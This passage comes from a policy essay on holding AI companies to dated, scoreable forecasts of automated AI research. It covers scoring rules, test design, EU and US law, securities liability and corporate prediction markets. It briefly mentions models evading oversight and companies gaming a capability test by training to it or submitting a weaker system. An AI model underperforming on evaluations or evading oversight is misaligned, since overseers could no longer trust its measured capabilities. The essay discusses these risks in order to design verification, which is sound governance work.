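Observers can score a forecast more than once if it gives several dates. If the system first passed in September 2028, the Brier scores for the three dates would be 0.04, 0.30 and 0.06. Their average of about 0.14 is better than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every date, since lower scores are better. A failed 55% forecast isn't a serious error, so the correction only has to state the result plainly.

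The pass mark of 25 separates strong systems from weak ones fairly well. A system that succeeds on 60% of such projects would pass about 94% of the time, and one that succeeds on 40% would pass about 10% of the time. But a company that could take the test five times with fresh tasks would give the weaker system a chance of

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%,

so the forecast also has to limit the number of attempts.

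If people had to do all 50 projects first to establish how long they take, that step of the test alone would require more than four years of a researcher's time. The judge could avoid most of this work by collecting projects that researchers elsewhere have finished but not yet published, provided those researchers recorded their hours.

Predictions that come due sooner would let readers judge before 2028 whether a company forecasts well. In his Redwood Research assessment of Amodei's forecast about code, Greenblatt asked for predictions covering the next 3 to 12 months, with clear resolution criteria. For example, a company could predict which engineering tasks its AI will do alone. He also wanted Anthropic to publish its figures in official documents such as system cards, because these go through more checks than interview remarks do. OpenAI could add a forecast for June 2027 that uses the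 same test with week-long projects.

### What the law required in December 2026

European policy comes closest to requiring a forecast. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that sell general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice, which is voluntary to sign, gives them a way to show that they comply (European Commission). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign to define tiers of risk and say what safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions.

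This duty covers part of the template, but each company defines its own tiers, and no outside judge has to score the estimates when their dates arrive. The chapter lists automating AI research among the capabilities that can create risk, but it isn't one of the four risks that every company must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company could therefore comply without forecasting when its research will run without people. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

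The public may never see these estimates. Companies give the full document to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary, which doesn't have to include the dates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary for the EU and the framework that California requires.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they define dangerous levels of capability and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see these summaries. The law doesn't require companies to say when they expect to reach a threshold. It does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic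 risk, with fines of up to $1 million. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, which would protect most honest forecasts that turn out wrong.

Publication alone doesn't let outsiders check a company's claims. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares transparency without verification to a law that makes companies publish accounts that no auditor checks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a White House deadline of 31 December 2026 for companies to hire outside safety auditors. If companies meet it, their claims will become somewhat easier to check. An auditor could also check past forecasts, but only if its contract covered them.

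Three bills before Congress would go further:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would make large developers publish their risk thresholds and how they decide on internal use, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which describes the July version. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.
- **The MONITOR Act** would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
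- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and have them test models before internal use as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them.

Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to publish dated forecasts in any of the three. The growth limits in the SAFE AI Act would come closest, because a company would have to state in advance a number that an evaluator could check. But the limit is only a maximum, so a company that expects slow progress could still ask for a high one. Most of the bill's measures would also start 18 months after it became law, so to apply by the end of March 2028, they would have had to become law by the end of September 2026.

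OpenAI wants the law to make companies, itself included, publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible system in which companies would publish reports on their tracking, with trade secrets removed, and give measurements to CAISI. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would evaluate those measurements. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeated the call for shared measures in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

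Shared measures would give anyone judging a forecast something to score it against, which would be a substantial gain even though OpenAI's plan doesn't ask companies for dates, but these measures don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan reads as a list of duties, although the duties form a sequence and OpenAI doesn't state their prerequisites. An obvious prerequisite for tracking self-improvement is an agreed way to measure it, and OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable one. A law could require dated forecasts while CAISI is still working on a common test, because a company can define its own test in the forecast.

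### One date for investors, another for regulators

A company raising money benefits from predicting an early date. Investors who believe AI will soon do research may pay more for the company's shares, and journalists will write about the prediction. If the date later slips, the company will already have spent the money it raised.

A company has reason to give regulators a later date. Under the European code, a company that reaches a higher risk tier must introduce the safeguards it promised for that tier. Even early signs of danger can slow a company's work. In August 2026, OpenAI voluntarily applied restrictions that slowed training of its Astra model, after only preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities under the company's own safety rules. OpenAI then published the restrictions' effect, so companies don't always act on the incentive to delay. But a company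 with less money or a closer rival might find reasons to doubt such evidence.

Because these incentives conflict, a regulator can check a company's forecasts by comparing what it tells each audience. Suppose a company tells investors that it expects an automated researcher by March 2028, but tells the AI Office that it doesn't expect a model in the next risk tier before 2030. The two dates may be consistent, because an automated researcher that works under supervision might not reach that tier. But if the company can't explain the difference in a paragraph, at least one of the dates is probably wrong.

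### What American securities law leaves unpunished

American investors can sue a company that misleads them, but the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour that shields forward-looking statements from lawsuits. These statements include sales projections and plans for future products. Congress wanted companies to share their expectations without being sued every time they were wrong.

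A company can qualify for protection in either of two main ways. It can label the statement as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about what could make the result different. It is also protected if investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. A chief executive who carelessly names a date that the company's engineers doubt may therefore face no liability. Some courts have held that good enough warnings protect the company even if the speaker knew the statement was false.

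The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the government's securities regulator can still act. It covers companies that already file public reports, such as Google's parent Alphabet, but not statements made in an initial public offering. A laboratory whose shares are not yet public has to use other defences. One is that the statement was too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, which Tesla's lawyers argued about its self-driving forecasts. That defence gives companies a reason to leave out the details that would make their forecasts checkable.

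The safe harbour also doesn't cover claims about the present, such as "AI writes 90% of our code" (as opposed to the forecast "AI will write 90% of our code by June"). Investors can sue over such a claim if it is false and they lost money because of it.

Only people who bought or sold the company's securities can sue for damages under these rules, so a ministry that relied on the forecast and prepared for the wrong year has no claim, and neither does a student who gave up programming because of it. The 1995 law also creates no duty to update a forecast, so a company that stops believing its own can often just stop mentioning it.

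### Prediction markets at Google and Ford

Employees often know that a project is late before company leaders admit it. Prediction markets are one way to collect that knowledge. Employees trade contracts that might pay one token if a project finishes on time and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.40 tokens implies roughly a 40% chance that the project will finish on time.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) covers markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of fuels and other basic materials. Google ran 270 markets between 2005 and 2007, and 1,465 employees traded in them. Prizes were small, about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter.

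Ford employees used prediction markets to forecast weekly sales of six vehicle lines. The markets' average squared error was 26% lower than that of the company's expert forecaster, which means their typical error was only about 14% smaller. With just 78 forecasts to compare, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. The evidence from Google is stronger. Its markets on demand for products such as Gmail had a squared error 27% lower than that of forecasts derived from ranges that in-house experts had set, although those experts may have put less effort into the ranges than Ford's forecaster put into his forecasts.

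Google's markets did worst on the question most relevant here, whether projects would finish on schedule. When the price implied a 50% chance, the researchers estimated the true chance at about 25%. This estimate comes from only 38 markets, but the bias was large enough that it is unlikely to be luck. Prices showed no clear optimistic bias in markets on product quality and demand, and a slight pessimistic bias in those on outside news.

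People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success, perhaps to impress managers or because they believed in their work. New employees were also unusually optimistic. Experienced engineers at headquarters bet against the optimists and made better returns. Mood also affected prices. When Google's share price rose 2%, prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher, though the effect soon faded.

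The optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and the less successful ones left. At Ford, markets on new car features also overestimated how much customers would like them. But traders could express optimism only by buying, so the researchers couldn't separate optimism from a general preference for buying. The published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), identifies an optimistic bias only at Google.

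An AI laboratory could run similar markets on its own milestones. Google has experience with them, and had already started a new internal market by the end of 2021, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021). The older results support using markets for goals due within a quarter. They provide little evidence about how well markets would forecast a goal for March 2028, because traders improved by seeing many results, and there will be only one first automated researcher. Staff who would become rich if the company succeeded might also forecast less cautiously than Google's engineers did about Gmail.

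Managers may not want to know what a prediction market forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies other than Google where senior managers shut down or restricted markets that had forecast trouble with projects, one of which became a well-known failure. At Google, by contrast, an executive admitted at a company-wide meeting that the market had correctly forecast that the company would miss a hiring goal, which it had by then missed six quarters in a row. Google changed its plans and met the goal that quarter. Managers may also have a legal reason to avoid such markets. If a market reveals that an important project is failing, employees who see the price may have inside information, and the company may have to restrict their share trading or tell investors early. Google avoided this by not running markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price.

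Google also advised its teams to set quarterly goals that they would meet about 65% of the time, and any laboratory could do the same. A reader who knows that rule can assume each goal has roughly a 65% chance of being met, and can check after a few dozen goals whether the company follows the rule.

### Three objections

**Penalties may discourage forecasts.** Greenblatt worried that even his criticism of Amodei would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and he promised to praise those who made meaningful ones. A fine for every missed date would discourage them much more, since the easiest way to avoid it is to publish no dates.

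Fines that depend on the Brier score would be fairer, but they would have to be enormous. Suppose a company believes it has a 30% chance and announces 70%. Its expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.37, an increase of 0.16. If the bolder number brings in an extra $100 million from investors, a fine would remove the gain only if it exceeded

$100 million / 0.16 = $625 million

for each full point of the score. No legislature is likely to fine a company that much for a bad guess. A more realistic law would punish companies for failing to publish the result, and leave the public to judge their accuracy.

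**Disclosure may help rivals.** A sudden change in a company's forecast could reveal that a new method works. To limit this risk, the company can seal its forecast by publishing only a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. It first adds a long random string to the text so that nobody can find the forecast by trying likely dates. When the forecast date arrives, the company releases the forecast and the string, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. A dishonest company could seal ten different forecasts and open only the one that came true, so companies should also have to file a copy with a regulator and seal only one forecast per question. Sealing doesn't help a city or university that needs to plan now, but the regulator could publish the median of several companies' forecasts without identifying who made each one.

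**A published target may distort the work it measures.** If a company's reputation depends on 50 research projects, its staff will train the system to do projects like those. This risk exists even without forecasts. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A company could therefore pass the test while its AI still chose poor research questions. Drawing the projects from a secret pool makes this harder. The judge can also replace the pool each year and include projects in which the AI must choose the question.

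A deadline can also tempt managers to skip safety checks. It helps that the probabilities in the template already allow for pauses made for safety reasons. Separating the forecast from the target would also help, for instance by having people whose bonuses don't depend on the date write the forecast. If passing the test triggers legal duties, a company might instead try to avoid passing by submitting a weaker system or asking for a delay. The judge should therefore set the test date and have access to every model that the company uses internally.
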